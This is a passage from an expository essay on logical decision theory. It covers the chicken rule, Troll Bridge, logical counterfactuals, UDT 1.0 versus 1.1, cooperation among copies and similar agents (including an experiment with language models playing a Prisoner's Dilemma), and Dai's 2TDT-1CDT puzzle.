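One repair is to have the agent first check whether PA proves that it will not take some action and, if so, take that action at once. This is called the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers head towards each other. In the 5-and-10 problem, the rule breaks the argument at step 2. PA proves from the world-program that A = 10 → U = 10. If it also proved P, it would prove that taking the $10 yields both 10 and 0, and hence that the agent does not take the $10. The rule would then make the agent take it. As long as PA is consistent, it can never prove that the agent will not take a given action, so it cannot use explosion to prove arbitrary implications about that action.

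Under this rule, the agent cannot prove what it will do, however obvious the choice, because a proof would make it do something else. If its axioms were inconsistent, it could prove that it would not take any of its actions, so it would take whichever it checked first, even if that were a disaster. The rule also requires searching through infinitely many proofs. A real program has to stop, so its designer has to make it search further for proofs about its own actions than for proofs about payoffs.

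The other repair is the best-first search that Soares and Fallenstein describe, combined with a halting oracle. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can determine whether any program will ever stop, and so whether a search for a proof would succeed. Suppose PA could prove that this agent will not take action a. By explosion, PA would also prove that a leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent first looks for proofs that an action leads to the best outcome, so it would return either a or another action with such a proof. It cannot return a if PA is consistent, since PA has proved that it won't. So either the agent gets the best outcome or PA cannot rule out any of its actions, in which case the implications the agent finds are genuine. Soares and Fallenstein credit this result to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

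No computer can contain a halting oracle, but they accept this because they are trying to define a good choice, and a definition need not provide a way to compute one. They are more troubled by two other limits. The agent can identify the best action only if a proof shows that it leads to a particular outcome. There may be no such proof if the environment involves chance, or if it contains other agents who are searching for proofs about this one.

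The method also fails when the agent uses it to evaluate a program other than itself. Suppose a program always returns Low, in an environment where High, Med and Low would yield 3, 2 and 1. PA easily proves that this program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, it yields 3. If the search checks Med before High, it selects Med as the program's best option. The repair therefore protects the agent's own choice, but material implication is still not a good account of what would have happened.

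### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge is a decision problem for agents that already avoid the 5-and-10 problem. Abram Demski explains it in the post *Troll Bridge* and credits its results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, which a troll will blow up if she crosses for a bad reason. In the basic version, a bad reason means that her logic, PA, is inconsistent. Her utility is 10 for crossing safely, −10 for being blown up, and 0 for going through the stream instead. She takes the action for which she can prove the highest utility, and stays off the bridge if she proves nothing useful.

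Let Q be the statement "the agent crosses → her utility is −10". PA can reason as follows.

1. Suppose that PA proves Q, and that the agent nevertheless crosses.
2. Given her code, she crosses only if PA has also proved a better figure for crossing, either 10 or 0.
3. PA can retrace the search that made her cross, so it proves that she crosses, and hence that −10 equals some other number. PA is therefore inconsistent.
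4. The troll blows up the bridge, and her utility is −10.
5. So if PA proves Q, then Q is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q.

She can also prove that the stream is worth 0, so she takes the stream.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up if she crossed. She reasons as if crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent, when arithmetic is presumably consistent whatever she does. He does not object to her staying off the bridge, because an agent who acts only on proof cannot prove that her logic is consistent, and so cannot prove that the bridge is safe.

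In Demski's second version, the agent weighs probabilities but still stays off the bridge, although one might expect her to decide that her logic is very probably sound and take the risk. She gives probability 0 to anything she can refute. Under a chicken rule for probabilities, she crosses if her probability of crossing is 0, and stays off if her probability of staying off is 0. Otherwise she picks the action with the higher expected utility, and stays off if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge if she crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose she can prove that crossing yields −10 but crosses anyway. Expected utility cannot be her reason, so she must be following the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, she can therefore prove that crossing yields −10, so she stays off.

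The size of the loss makes no difference. If the agent lost only 0.000001 in the explosion, a sensible agent would cross as long as she thought her chance of getting the 10 was more than about one in ten million. This agent still refuses, because she is certain that there would be an explosion if she crossed.

Replacing the chicken rule with random experiments does not help either. An agent might occasionally cross at random to learn that the bridge is safe, but this also counts as crossing for a bad reason, and if the troll punishes it, the same proof applies. The proof stops only agents that reason about their own code, so it does not stop an agent that learns from rewards without doing any logic. That agent may still fail to learn that crossing is safe if the troll punishes its experiments, but if it starts out optimistic, it crosses and keeps crossing.

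One reader of the post complained that the argument depends on an arbitrary detail, namely what the agent does when she proves nothing useful. Demski replied that a theory of choice should not depend on this, and that one can adjust the troll to suit a modified agent. Another reader thought it was sane for the agent to reason that if she crosses, she must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so her logic is broken, so she had better not cross. Demski answered that a chess player considering a move should work out what follows from it on the board, not reason that only a lunatic would make it, that a lunatic would play the rest of the game badly, and that the move therefore loses. The move may look mad only because she has ruled it out. Demski's answer seems right, and it applies equally to the cosmic ray case. In both cases, the agent judges an action by what it would reveal about her,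 as a follower of EDT does in the smoking lesion problem.

Troll Bridge also counts against a more ambitious proposal. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that the length of proofs could identify the real logical counterfactuals. A consequence would count if it had a short proof from the supposition, rather than only a long one that goes through a contradiction. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a version of Troll Bridge without the troll, in which one action pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while any other action pays 5.

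In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski considers giving the agent a separate set of beliefs about what would happen if she took each action. The only firm requirement is that these beliefs be right about the action she actually takes. She could then prove that crossing implies −10 and still believe that she would get 10 if she crossed, so the proof would no longer stop her. But this requirement permits almost any beliefs about the other actions, including those that lead to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Demski also argues that if these beliefs differ from the agent's conditional expectations, someone could exploit her by offering bets that together guarantee her a loss. He therefore wants the two to agree in real situations and differ only inside hypothetical ones like the proof above. He admits that he has not constructed a theory that achieves this.

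### Setting a node in a graph

TDT and FDT avoid explosion by using a graph instead of a list of axioms, so setting the agent's output to "two boxes" changes only the nodes downstream of it. The facts about her code that would contradict this setting are either missing from the graph or upstream of the output, with the arrows connecting them to it cut. No contradiction arises because she doesn't derive everything that follows from the supposition.

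This works as long as the graph contains the right arrows. Suppose that 123 × 456 were 56,089 instead of 56,088. The displays of both distant calculators would presumably change. Would 122 × 456 also be one higher, since it is the same product less 456? Arithmetic connects every such fact with every other, so the person drawing the graph has to decide which to change. Schwarz raises the same problem for FDT itself. If an agent supposes that FDT gives a different output in one decision problem, can she hold its outputs in all the others fixed? If not, she might choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

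Soares and Fallenstein divide the difficulty into two parts. To build the graph, an agent has to recognise algorithms in the physical processes that carry them out, even when they are in another programming language or deliberately disguised. She then needs a rule for how changing one algorithm's output affects others. The effect is clear for a program that calls hers, but not for one that merely tends to agree with hers, or for an agent who acts on an imperfect model of her.

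Barnett reports that Yudkowsky and Soares consider the problem "technical rather than philosophical", because people can generally tell what would follow from a different output. Barnett grants this for the sake of argument. Philosophers have no agreed analysis of causation either, and nobody regards that as fatal to causal decision theory. But its proponents at least have Pearl's methods for working out what causes what.

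*Operationalizing FDT* tries to specify both the rule and the graph. An agent following CDT cannot have observed anything downstream of her act, because all of it lies in the future, but in a logical graph she may have. Parfit's hitchhiker is already in the city when she decides whether to pay, yet "I am in the city" is downstream of "my algorithm pays", since the driver rescued her because he predicted that she would pay. The post therefore defines a "logical do-operator" by whether the agent cuts the arrows leading into her decision node and whether she forgets what she has observed about the nodes downstream of it, a choice that does not arise in CDT.

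| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut incoming arrows** | Keeps the money | Pays the driver |
| **Leave incoming arrows** | Keeps the money (this is EDT) | Pays the driver |

If being rescued is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1, an agent who forgets that she is in the city compares 999 for paying with 0 for refusing, while an agent who remembers counts only the cost of paying.

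The two versions that involve forgetting give different results in a logical form of XOR blackmail. An agent has somehow proved that either she will die soon or she will burn $10, but not both, and burning the money is not upstream of dying. She burns the money if she leaves the incoming arrows in place, because burning it is then still good news, but not if she cuts them. The post's main text leaves the choice between the two versions open, although its final formulation cuts the arrows. An agent who wants to follow FDT needs both to forget and to cut the arrows, and critics like Schwarz find the forgetting unreasonable in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

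The post proposes finding the graph by looking at which logical facts are independent of each other given which others, much as Pearl does with physical variables. This requires probabilities that are not already close to 0 or 1, so an agent who knows too much would have to return to an earlier state of ignorance. Another suggestion is to treat two facts as connected if their shortest proofs share structure, which an agent can check even when she knows both. One commenter objected that this could detect only positive connections, since having a proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove. Another difficulty is that several graphs can fit the same pattern of independence but disagree about what happens when the agent sets a node. The post's own procedure starts from an intuitive guess about the graph and then checks it against the probabilities. This is better than having no check,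 but the result still depends heavily on the guess.

### Attempts to do without the impossible supposition

Some writers think the whole problem comes from choosing the wrong supposition. Schwarz asks why an agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood when she could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". The second supposition is contingent, because there are possible agents who choose A. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares instead assume that the agent is certain she follows FDT and remains certain of this under every supposition.

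Schwarz's version works well in Newcomb's problem. If the agent had been a one-boxer all along, the predictor would have examined a one-boxer and filled the box. It is less successful when two programs match without sharing a history. Suppose that two engineers independently write identical code, and their programs meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If one program had been a different kind of agent, its engineer would have written different code, but the other engineer's code would have been the same. The supposition therefore gives the first program no reason to cooperate. FDT recommends cooperation here, since both moves depend on the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly, in a passage that *Contaminated Worlds Theory* quotes, that the agent cannot simply imagine that she computes another function. She also has to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function makes different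 predictions, which brings back the original problem. A causal decision theorist may reply that a coincidence between two engineers should not matter, so the case counts against Schwarz's version only for those who accept FDT's idea of dependence.

Barnett reads the twin problem differently. The agent knows that her twin uses the same decision function as she does, and she knows which function that is. When she supposes that her function were different, she has to give up one of these beliefs. Barnett has her give up the second, so that whichever function she uses, her twin uses it too. This gives the verdict he wants when the description of the problem guarantees that the two functions match. An agent who had discovered the match by comparing source code would still need a reason to hold the match fixed when she supposes that her code were different.

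Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* makes the same distinction more precisely. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can refer to one particular mathematical function, or to whichever function the agent uses in a given possible world. On the second reading, "my algorithm outputs two-boxing" is contingent, just as "the tallest person in the room is a dentist" is. The two readings are equivalent only if the agent is certain which function she uses and remains certain of it even when she supposes that its output is different, an assumption Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Few people know themselves this well, but Kocurek mentions someone who has learned her algorithm from years of therapy or invasive brain scans, and a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she is sure she would follow it whatever it recommended.

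This shows that human agents can usually manage without counterpossibles. But Kocurek accepts that the assumption may be reasonable for artificial agents with access to their own source code, the kind of agents FDT was intended for.

Kocurek thinks the problem can be solved even for these agents. Philosophers have several theories of counterpossibles, including some that add impossible worlds to the possible ones and some that add mathematical facts to causal models. He prefers to treat an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. This helps with another of Schwarz's objections, that an agent's probabilities become incoherent if she remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing that they have a false consequence. Kocurek separates the theorist's logical vocabulary from the agent's, so the theorist can assign probabilities that obey the usual rules even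 though the agent, in her own terms, is supposing a contradiction. This makes the supposition coherent, but it does not determine whether box B is empty under it. That depends on which reinterpretations are reasonable, and Kocurek concedes that this varies with context and that in a sense the problem remains.

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, rejects logical counterfactuals altogether. In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020), she imagines a robot that learns that its source code is A and then takes action X, believing that it could have taken Y. Later it runs A and finds that A always returns X in that situation. She asks what the robot should now make of its belief that it could have taken Y.

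One of Taylor's answers is that there is no fact about what would have happened. The robot was merely uncertain which action it would take, and from its position at the time both were possible. It could still use material implications to choose, as the proof-searching agent does. Taylor recognises that this approach allows spurious proofs and probably needs something like the chicken rule, which exposes it to Troll Bridge. The approach also makes it hard to criticise anyone else's choice. An observer with enough computing power to know what the robot would do will find that every implication that assumes the other action is trivially true, so she cannot say that the robot chose badly.

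Taylor came to prefer another answer, that if the robot had taken Y, its source code would have been different. Its programmers would have written some other program, B, and the robot would have seen that its code was B. This involves no logical contradiction, because a robot that took Y would not be running A. For the same reason, a proof that A returns X no longer makes every claim about taking Y true.

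Demski objected in the comments that the worlds in which the robot runs other code may differ from the real one in ways that should not affect its choice. Suppose it has chosen between left and right many times, and left has always paid 10 and right 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a robot that goes right despite this experience. The most plausible world containing such a robot may be one where going right pays 100. The real robot would then go right for a payoff it has no chance of receiving. Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals are at least as odd. If a robot built to maximise some quantity took the worse option, it would be easier to believe that it was not really a maximiser than that maximising required the worse option. This is a fair point about which supposition is more believable, but the robot needs to know what going right would pay in the world it is in, and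 the most believable explanation of its going right may be a poor guide to that. Taylor expected her approach to have a lot in common with EDT.

The robot could limit the disruption by supposing that its code were like A except for an instruction to go right on this one occasion. The rest of the world could then stay much as it is, and going right would yield 5. But Taylor acknowledges that such a special case is a "stupid" reason to act, and that the troll in a version of Troll Bridge could punish the robot for it.

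## Copies, near-copies and unknown opponents

The simplest two-agent case is a Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies that receive the same input. Both players run program S on input X. The output of S on X fixes both moves, so S has only two cases to compare. If S returns "cooperate", each player gets 3, and if it returns "defect", each gets 1, so S cooperates. The copy has its own goals, but for this calculation it behaves like a predictor whose rule F is "do whatever S does".

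A follower of CDT objects that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does. This argument relies on the two cells of the payoff table in which the players make different moves. Logical decision theorists reply that those outcomes are impossible, because one program cannot return two different outputs on the same input. Both sides recommend choosing the better of the available outcomes, but they disagree about which outcomes are available.

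The logical decision theorist's argument depends on both copies receiving the same input. Two physical copies soon see different things, if only because one is in the left room and the other is in the right. The outputs of their shared algorithm, S(left) and S(right), are then separate mathematical facts, and supposing something about one does not automatically settle the other.

### Copies with different inputs

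In 2010 Dai published an example that his own algorithm could not solve. Omega tells an agent that it has just copied her and given each copy a number, 1 or 2. Her number is 1. Each copy must choose option A or B without talking to the other. If they choose different options, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing.

Given the input "1", Dai's original algorithm, which he now calls UDT 1.0, has to determine what S(1) = A implies about S(2). If it implies that S(2) = A, then by symmetry S(1) = B implies that S(2) = B, so both options are worth nothing and the agent has no reason to prefer either. If it implies that S(2) = B, then by symmetry S(1) = B implies that S(2) = A, so both options are worth $10 and the agent may as well choose A. But the other copy, given the input "2", reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

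Dai's solution, UDT 1.1, first chooses a policy without using the input. A policy is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and there are four possible policies here.

| Policy | Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | $0 |
| 2 | B | B | $0 |
| 3 | A | B | $10 |
| 4 | B | A | $10 |

Policies 3 and 4 tie, so the copies also have to break the tie the same way. They do, because they run the same code. If the code takes the tied policy that comes first on its list, both copies select policy 3, so copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

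*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) presents the two versions side by side, where M is the mathematical intuition, E is a combination of execution histories, and f is a policy.

UDT 1.0: on input X, return the Y that maximises Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

UDT 1.1: find the f that maximises Σ M(f, E) × U(E), then on input X return f(X)

UDT 1.0 does a new calculation for each input. UDT 1.1 does one calculation before it receives any input, to choose a policy that assigns an option to every possible input, and then looks up the answer. That calculation can be enormous, since two options and 20 possible inputs give more than a million policies.

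UDT 1.0 could still succeed with a suitable mathematical intuition, M. If M predicted, when copy 1 used it, that copy 2 would choose B whatever copy 1 did, and predicted, when copy 2 used it, that copy 1 would choose A, each copy would make the right choice. But the coordination would then come from M, and nothing in the algorithm explains how M would arrive at those predictions.

Several readers found Dai's problem too easy, since 1 goes naturally with A and 2 with B. Dai replied that he was asking whether an agent could find the right choice by considering logical correlation alone, not whether anyone could find it at all. The readers' solution relies on both copies ordering the labels the same way. If Omega had labelled the copies ♠ and ♣, a program that sorts the suits alphabetically would put clubs first, while one that ranks them as in bridge would put spades first. Exact copies share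 an ordering, but two different programs with the same goal may not.

Without labels, exact copies have to randomise. If each tosses her own fair coin, they choose different options half the time and average $5. Talking would not help deterministic copies, because both would send the same message. If they can also toss independent coins, they can each generate a long random number, compare the two, and let the copy with the larger number take A.

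UDT 1.0 can also go wrong when the two inputs call for the same choice. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and lets her choose $10 or $20. He pays only if she would have chosen the same amount after the other result. If she expects she would have taken $10 after tails, under UDT 1.0 she may take $10 after heads, and vice versa. Under UDT 1.1 she compares whole policies and takes $20 either way.

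### Three copies and a button

Even when copies share a goal and a program, a single copy may have no positive reason to follow the policy that is best for all of them. Suppose that three unlabeled copies can each press a button. Each press subtracts 1 from the group's total, and the group gains 5 if at least two copies press. Each copy wants to maximize the group's total.

| Copies that press | Total |
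|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |

All three must use the same probability of pressing, p. The expected total is

−3p(1 − p)² + 9p²(1 − p) + 2p³ = −3p + 15p² − 10p³

which is highest when p is about 0.887. The copies then expect 2.162, slightly more than the 2 they would get if they always pressed. (With numbers they could do better still, since copies 1 and 2 could press while copy 3 did not, for a total of 3.)

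Suppose one copy takes as given that the other two will each press with probability 0.887, and asks whether she should press. Her press changes the result only if exactly one of the others presses, which has probability 2 × 0.887 × 0.113, or 0.2. A one in five chance of earning 5 is worth 1, which is what the press costs, so the expected total is 2.162 whether she presses or not.

So a copy who reasons causally is as willing to depart from the best policy as to follow it. If she were certain that the other two would press, she would not press, and would get 3 instead of 2. If she thought neither would press, she would not press either, since pressing alone would lose 1. A policy of never pressing is therefore also stable, although it yields nothing.

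*CDT=EDT=UDT* describes a general result of Jessica Taylor's along these lines. If a causal agent is suitably uncertain about which of several indistinguishable decisions she is making, she can follow any optimal policy, but also some that are not optimal. A comment on the post gives the example of a driver on a road with two exits that look the same, who cannot remember whether she has already passed one. Leaving at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and passing both is worth 2, so she should always drive on. But suppose her policy is to leave. Then she must be at the first exit, and if she drove on just this once, she would leave at the second and get 0. She therefore has no reason to change, even though she gets 1 when she could have had 2.

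An agent who follows UDT 1.1 avoids this because she chooses for every copy at once. For that to make sense, the other copies have to be running her program. (Whether it still makes sense for players who run the same program but want different things is a separate problem.)

### What counts as the same algorithm

In a 2019 critique of FDT, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagined an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign whenever the ordinary one does not, and omits it whenever the ordinary one shows it. If the foreign calculator's minus sign has its usual meaning, that calculator computes the negative of each answer. If the sign has the opposite meaning, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. Nothing in the machines themselves determines which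 description is right.

A defender of FDT can answer this example well by pointing out that, under either description, someone who learns what one calculator shows can work out what the other shows. An agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma likewise needs a way to work out the other player's output from her own, and the two programs do not have to be identical for that. Dai's algorithm already allowed for a subroutine that returns only the first bit of what S returns.

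This answer needs some limit on which translations count. Without one, someone could run any calculation and then match the states of a stone to its steps. The agent would learn nothing from such a translation, because she would have to know both outputs to construct it. It seems reasonable to require a translation that she could write down beforehand. But this requirement concerns what the agent can infer, so whether two machines run "the same algorithm" would depend partly on what she knows about them.

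How much two agents must have in common also depends on the problem. Defenders of FDT point out that an agent's decision procedure is usually much smaller than her whole mind. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone catches nothing, while either could safely catch a hare. Two strangers may do the same short calculation and both choose the stag. If the same two people each had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, with a bonus for drawing the same picture, they would probably draw different ones, because the drawings would depend on their memories and tastes.

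An agent therefore has to decide how broadly to describe her own procedure. On Schwarz's very broad reading of FDT, an agent who supposes that FDT recommends two-boxing is supposing that every FDT agent in history would two-box. At the other extreme, she could suppose only that this program returns a different output on this input. If her opponent follows FDT but runs on quite different code, the broad description gives her a reason to cooperate, but the narrow one might not. The formula for FDT does not specify which description to use. Humans have a further difficulty, which Dai lists among the open problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. UDT assumes that an agent has her source code and inputs as strings of symbols, which humans do not, and that she can treat correlations with other agents as mathematical problems.

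MacAskill also objected to the sharp line that FDT seems to draw. In a series of Newcomb problems, the process that fills the box could start as a mere statistical regularity, like the lesion, and gradually become more like a predictor reasoning about the agent. At some point, FDT must switch from two-boxing to one-boxing, although neighbouring cases hardly differ. One can soften the switch by giving the agent a probability that the process depends on her output. Her expected payoffs then change smoothly along the series, and her choice changes where the payoffs of the two options cross, as it would under any expected utility theory. However, if MacAskill is right that nothing settles whether two processes run the same algorithm, it is unclear what this would be a probability of.

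### Degrees of similarity

Suppose an agent learns that she and her opponent are 60% similar, meaning there is a 60% chance that her opponent's move will follow hers. She still cannot decide what to do, because she does not know what the opponent will do in the other 40% of cases. The table shows how high the chance must be for cooperation to be the better choice, under three assumptions about those cases. The first column of results uses the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the second uses 3, 2, 1 and 0.

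| If the opponent's move does not follow hers, it is | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Payoffs 3, 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always to defect | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Always to cooperate | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The opposite of hers | 5/7 | 3/4 |

With the usual payoffs, 60% similarity is enough under the first two assumptions but not the third. To use a measure of similarity, an agent therefore also needs a theory of how the other player behaves when its reasoning differs from hers.

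*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines a "b-similarity equilibrium" for games that look the same to every player. Suppose all the players use the same strategy s. A player considering a switch assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise stay with s. The players are in equilibrium if no switch would benefit her on this assumption. This is a Nash equilibrium when b = 0, while b = 1 requires the players to use the best strategy they could all share, as exact copies would.

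With the second set of payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If one player switches to cooperation and the other does too with probability b, the first player gains 2b − 1 on average. Switching is therefore worthwhile when b is above 1/2, whatever the players were doing before. Kundu and colleagues find the same threshold in their own Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium above 1/2.

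Kundu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a player can lose because of imperfect similarity. In a game with n players, a player's equilibrium payoff falls short of what she would get from the best shared strategy by at most (1 − bⁿ⁻¹) times the range of her possible payoffs. At b = 0.95, this limit is 5% of the range with two players but 37% with ten. For intermediate values of b, some games have no equilibrium of this kind. The concept also assumes that a player should count her own switch as evidence about the others, which a causal decision theorist denies. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the concept mainly as a description of behaviour.

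In one experiment, researchers told nine large language models, AI programs trained on text, how similar they were to their opponent on a scale from 0% to 100%, and had them play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Six of the models always defected at 0%, always cooperated at 100%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. One defected at every level, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. When the models worked out expected payoffs, they usually assumed that an opponent who did not match them would defect, though a few assumed it would do the opposite of what they did. In a further test with five models, only two recognised that a score based on coin tosses or die rolls was meaningless, and even those two sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. Many models will therefore act on a claim of similarity, but a score can justify cooperation only if it is evidence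 of how the opponent will choose.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which two people each submit a policy to play for them. Before choosing a move, each policy receives a number measuring how different the two policies are, possibly with random noise added. The people know how this number is produced and choose their policies with it in mind. This set-up avoids the question of what an agent should suppose about a similar opponent.

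The main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1. Each player's policy is a threshold. The player observes the distance between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player, and cooperates if the total is no higher than their own threshold. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the distance is 1/4. The first player then cooperates if their random amount is at most 1/4, which happens a quarter of the time, and the second cooperates half the time.

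If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate, and neither person gains by changing hers. Suppose one of them lowers her threshold by a small amount d. Her policy's chance of cooperating falls by 2d, because its threshold is lower and the distance between the policies has grown, and she gains 2d from this. The other policy's chance of cooperating falls by d, which loses her 3d, so overall she is worse off by d. By the same calculation, she would gain by lowering her threshold if cooperating gave the other player less than 2.

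This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and a CDT agent would accept it, because the policy she submits has a causal effect on the number the other policy receives. But the argument is about which policy to submit. If an agent had already seen a low number and were free to choose again, she would still defect under CDT, and a logical decision theorist would still have to say how the other agent's choice depended on hers.

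The similarity number does not determine a single equilibrium either. In the example, any shared threshold above 0 and up to 1 is an equilibrium, so two policies with a threshold of 0.3 would each cooperate 30% of the time. It is also an equilibrium for both to always defect. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, if the measure of difference can be chosen freely, players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least what that player could guarantee against a hostile opponent. This includes lopsided outcomes in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates two thirds of the time. They recover a fair result under further conditions. The game must be symmetric, and each player's move must add a fixed amount to each payoff whatever the other does. The measure must treat the players alike, give its lowest values to copies, and provide little information when it is high.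 If there is then an equilibrium that no other outcome improves on for both players, its payoffs are unique and equal.

Training networks to cooperate in this way is harder than showing that they can. The same researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated version of the dilemma, in which mutual cooperation paid −1 and mutual defection −5. The networks took turns adjusting to each other. In all 26 runs that started from random settings, they generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. After this stage the networks cooperated almost fully, but they lost much of that cooperation once they began adjusting to each other. In 26 of these runs the pair reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. A policy that cooperates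 with similar policies is the best reply to itself, but a network facing any other policy does at least as well by defecting.

### An unidentified defector

In all these cases the agent knows something about how similar her opponent is. Dai's puzzle "2TDT-1CDT" removes that knowledge. Two agents follow TDT and a third follows CDT. Two of the three, chosen at random, play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither knows which of the others she is facing.

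A TDT agent who has been picked has an even chance of facing the other TDT agent. If her computation returns "cooperate", she gets 3 against the TDT agent, who also cooperates, and 0 against the CDT agent, who defects, for an average of 1.5. If it returns "defect", everyone defects and she gets 1. So she cooperates. The CDT agent always faces a TDT agent, always defects, and gets 5.

If the third agent had also followed TDT, all three would have cooperated and got 3. Someone choosing the third agent would therefore do better to send a CDT agent, even if she followed TDT herself, provided the other two could not change how they reason. CDT agents have the same advantage in a large population where a fraction p follows TDT and the rest follow CDT. The TDT agents cooperate as long as p is above 1/3. They average 3p, while the CDT agents average 1 + 4p, so at p = 0.9 the TDT agents get 2.7 and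 the CDT agents get 4.6. If more successful agents had more offspring, CDT would spread until the TDT agents stopped cooperating.

Yudkowsky suggested that the two TDT agents might defect whenever the third agent followed CDT, to give its designer a reason to send a TDT agent instead. A designer who expected this would choose TDT, because her agent would get 3 with TDT and only 1 with CDT. If the threat fails, each of the two TDT agents gets 1 instead of 1.5. The threat also cannot deter a process that does not respond to incentives, such as a random mutation that produces a CDT agent in a population of TDT agents.

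A commenter on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* thought the puzzle was no serious problem for TDT, because you always benefit when other people believe their choices are correlated with yours and you know they are not, just as you benefit from being able to cheat when everyone else believes cheating is impossible. This explains why the CDT agent gets 5. A program that always defected would do equally well, and if the others could recognise either of them, they would defect and it would get only 1. But the TDT agents are not mistaken. They know they have a one-half chance of facing a CDT agent, and they cooperate because it is still their better option.

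Dai worried that a CDT agent in this position would not want to become more like a UDT agent, which makes it harder to call UDT a clear advance. Another commenter replied that no theory can do best against every opponent. In a game of chicken, a rock that always goes straight beats any sensible driver and does better than two such drivers would against each other. Dai answered that a rock is not a decision theory, so nobody is tempted to adopt its way of deciding, whereas CDT is one of the theories being compared.

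The best defence of TDT here is that a TDT agent could never have got the CDT agent's 5. If her computation had returned "defect", the other TDT agent would have defected too, and she would have got 1. This seems right, but two-boxers likewise say that one-boxers end up richer because one-boxers had better options. The puzzle also counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from what parents should hope for, since parents whose daughter was about to join this game as the third player would hope that she followed CDT.

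A TDT agent might try to get the same advantage by finding an unusual reason to defect that the other TDT agents would not think of. If only a few of them shared it, few would defect along with her, and she would usually benefit. Yudkowsky considered this possibility and thought the conditions for it were hard to meet, because the others can also reason that they should look for an unusual reason, and if all of them do, they all defect.

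## The same procedure with different goals

UDT 1.1 solves the numbered-copies problem because both copies want the same result, so the same policy is best for both. But two agents can run the same program and want different things, for example if the program reads the agent's utility function as part of its input. They may then rank the policies differently, and UDT 1.1 has no way to settle the disagreement.

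### A dilemma without symmetry

In an asymmetric version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose 0 or 1. If their choices are x1 and x2, player 1 gets 9·x2 − x1 and player 2 gets 10·x1 − x2. Choosing 1, or contributing, lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's payoff, by 10 if player 1 contributes and by 9 if player 2 does.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
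|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes | Contributes | 8 | 9 |
| Contributes | Does not | −1 | 10 |
| Does not | Contributes | 9 | −1 |
| Does not | Does not | 0 | 0 |

Each player does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, but both would rather that both contributed than that neither did.

Suppose both players follow UDT 1.1, and each evaluates policies by her own utility function. A policy specifies what the program returns for each player. Player 1's favourite policy is for only player 2 to contribute, and player 2's is for only player 1 to contribute. Each carries out her own part of her favourite policy, but the other player isn't following that policy, so neither contributes and both get 0.

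A player could instead suppose that only her own output were different, and ask what the other player would then do. Even in the symmetric dilemma, this leads to a regress that Yudkowsky listed among TDT's open problems. She has a reason to cooperate only if the other player will cooperate exactly when she does, and the other player is checking whether she meets the same condition. When the players and their payoffs are alike, Yudkowsky stops the regress by expecting both to reach the same conclusion, but he had no general method for players whose situations differ.

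That shortcut is unavailable when the payoffs are 9 and 10, because the program's output for player 1 and its output for player 2 are separate mathematical facts, like S(left) and S(right). The players can cooperate in several ways if they can randomise, even though 9 is close to 10. If player 2 always contributes and player 1 does so one time in five, they average 8.8 and 1, which both prefer to 0. If player 1 always contributes and player 2 does so one time in five, they average 0.8 and 9.8. Each player could regard the arrangement that favours her as the cooperative one. If both act on that view, each contributes one time in five, and they average 1.6 and 1.8.

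Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong contributor who worked on UDT, replied to Yudkowsky that asymmetric cases are hard because dividing gains fairly is hard. Players who already accepted some division as fair could write programs that recognise each other and carry it out. This seems right, but two agents with the same decision theory may still disagree about what is fair.

### Guards and inmates

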